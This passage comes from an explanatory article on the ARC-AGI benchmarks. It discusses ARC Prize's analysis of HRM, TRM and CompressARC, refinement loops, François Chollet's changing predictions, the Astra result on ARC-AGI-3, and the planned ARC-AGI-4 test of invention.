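| TRM (2025), author's own test | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20–34% | 4% |
| Cognizant's transformer (2026), company's own test | 75 million | 76% | 17% |

In August 2025, ARC Prize tested which parts of HRM were responsible for its performance. The two-speed design that gave the network its name contributed little, and an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score. Repeated refinement of the answer mattered much more. HRM also learned mostly from the example pairs of the puzzles it had to solve. When ARC Prize left out all the other training puzzles, HRM's score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 percent. This is legitimate, because every solver may study the example pairs, but HRM identifies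 each puzzle by a number and, unlike a person, cannot attempt one it has not trained on.

Isaac Liao's CompressARC takes this to the extreme by starting from random weights for each puzzle and training on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of its grids. ARC Prize notes that it uses no pretraining or outside data. Its scores are low, but gradient descent found some of the hidden rules without searching through programs, which is a problem for Chollet's third premise.

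ARC Prize identified the main theme of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system uses feedback to improve its answer to one puzzle step by step. Some teams had an LLM write programs, ran them on the example pairs, and sent the best ones back for revision. TRM and CompressARC refined their answers inside a network. Both kinds of loop work to some degree, which suggests that Chollet was right that a system needs to search while solving a puzzle, but too narrow about what it has to search through.

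These small networks are evidence against the claim that deep learning needs language or handwritten programs to solve unfamiliar puzzles. They are weak evidence about general intelligence, since they can only solve grid puzzles. Developers also gave them useful knowledge through extra training examples, typically made by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. From these, the networks learn that the rules rarely depend on orientation or colour. Cognizant also built the grids' two-dimensional layout into its transformer, and the company does not suggest that such specialised models can replace large ones.

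### What Chollet says now

In February 2026, Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and quickly if the big laboratories trained for it directly, according to posts relayed in a discussion among intenex, abixb and others. After the test's release, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The two statements are hard to apply together because he treated rapid improvement as a sign of progress but also expected it from training aimed at the test.

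ARC Prize's account of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not a claim of AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Still, the result considerably weakens the argument about interpolation. A critic can still say that Astra has only been shown to learn closed games, or that its developers prepared it for them, but can no longer say that a system built on an LLM cannot work out an unfamiliar game efficiently.

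The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal writes that it will require new ideas rather than known ones applied to new cases, which the organisers call the "invention gap". ARC Prize does not think recent mathematical proofs have closed this gap, because it attributes them to abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. A test of invention will need to define clearly what makes an idea new, because new proofs and new programs also consist of known steps in a new order.
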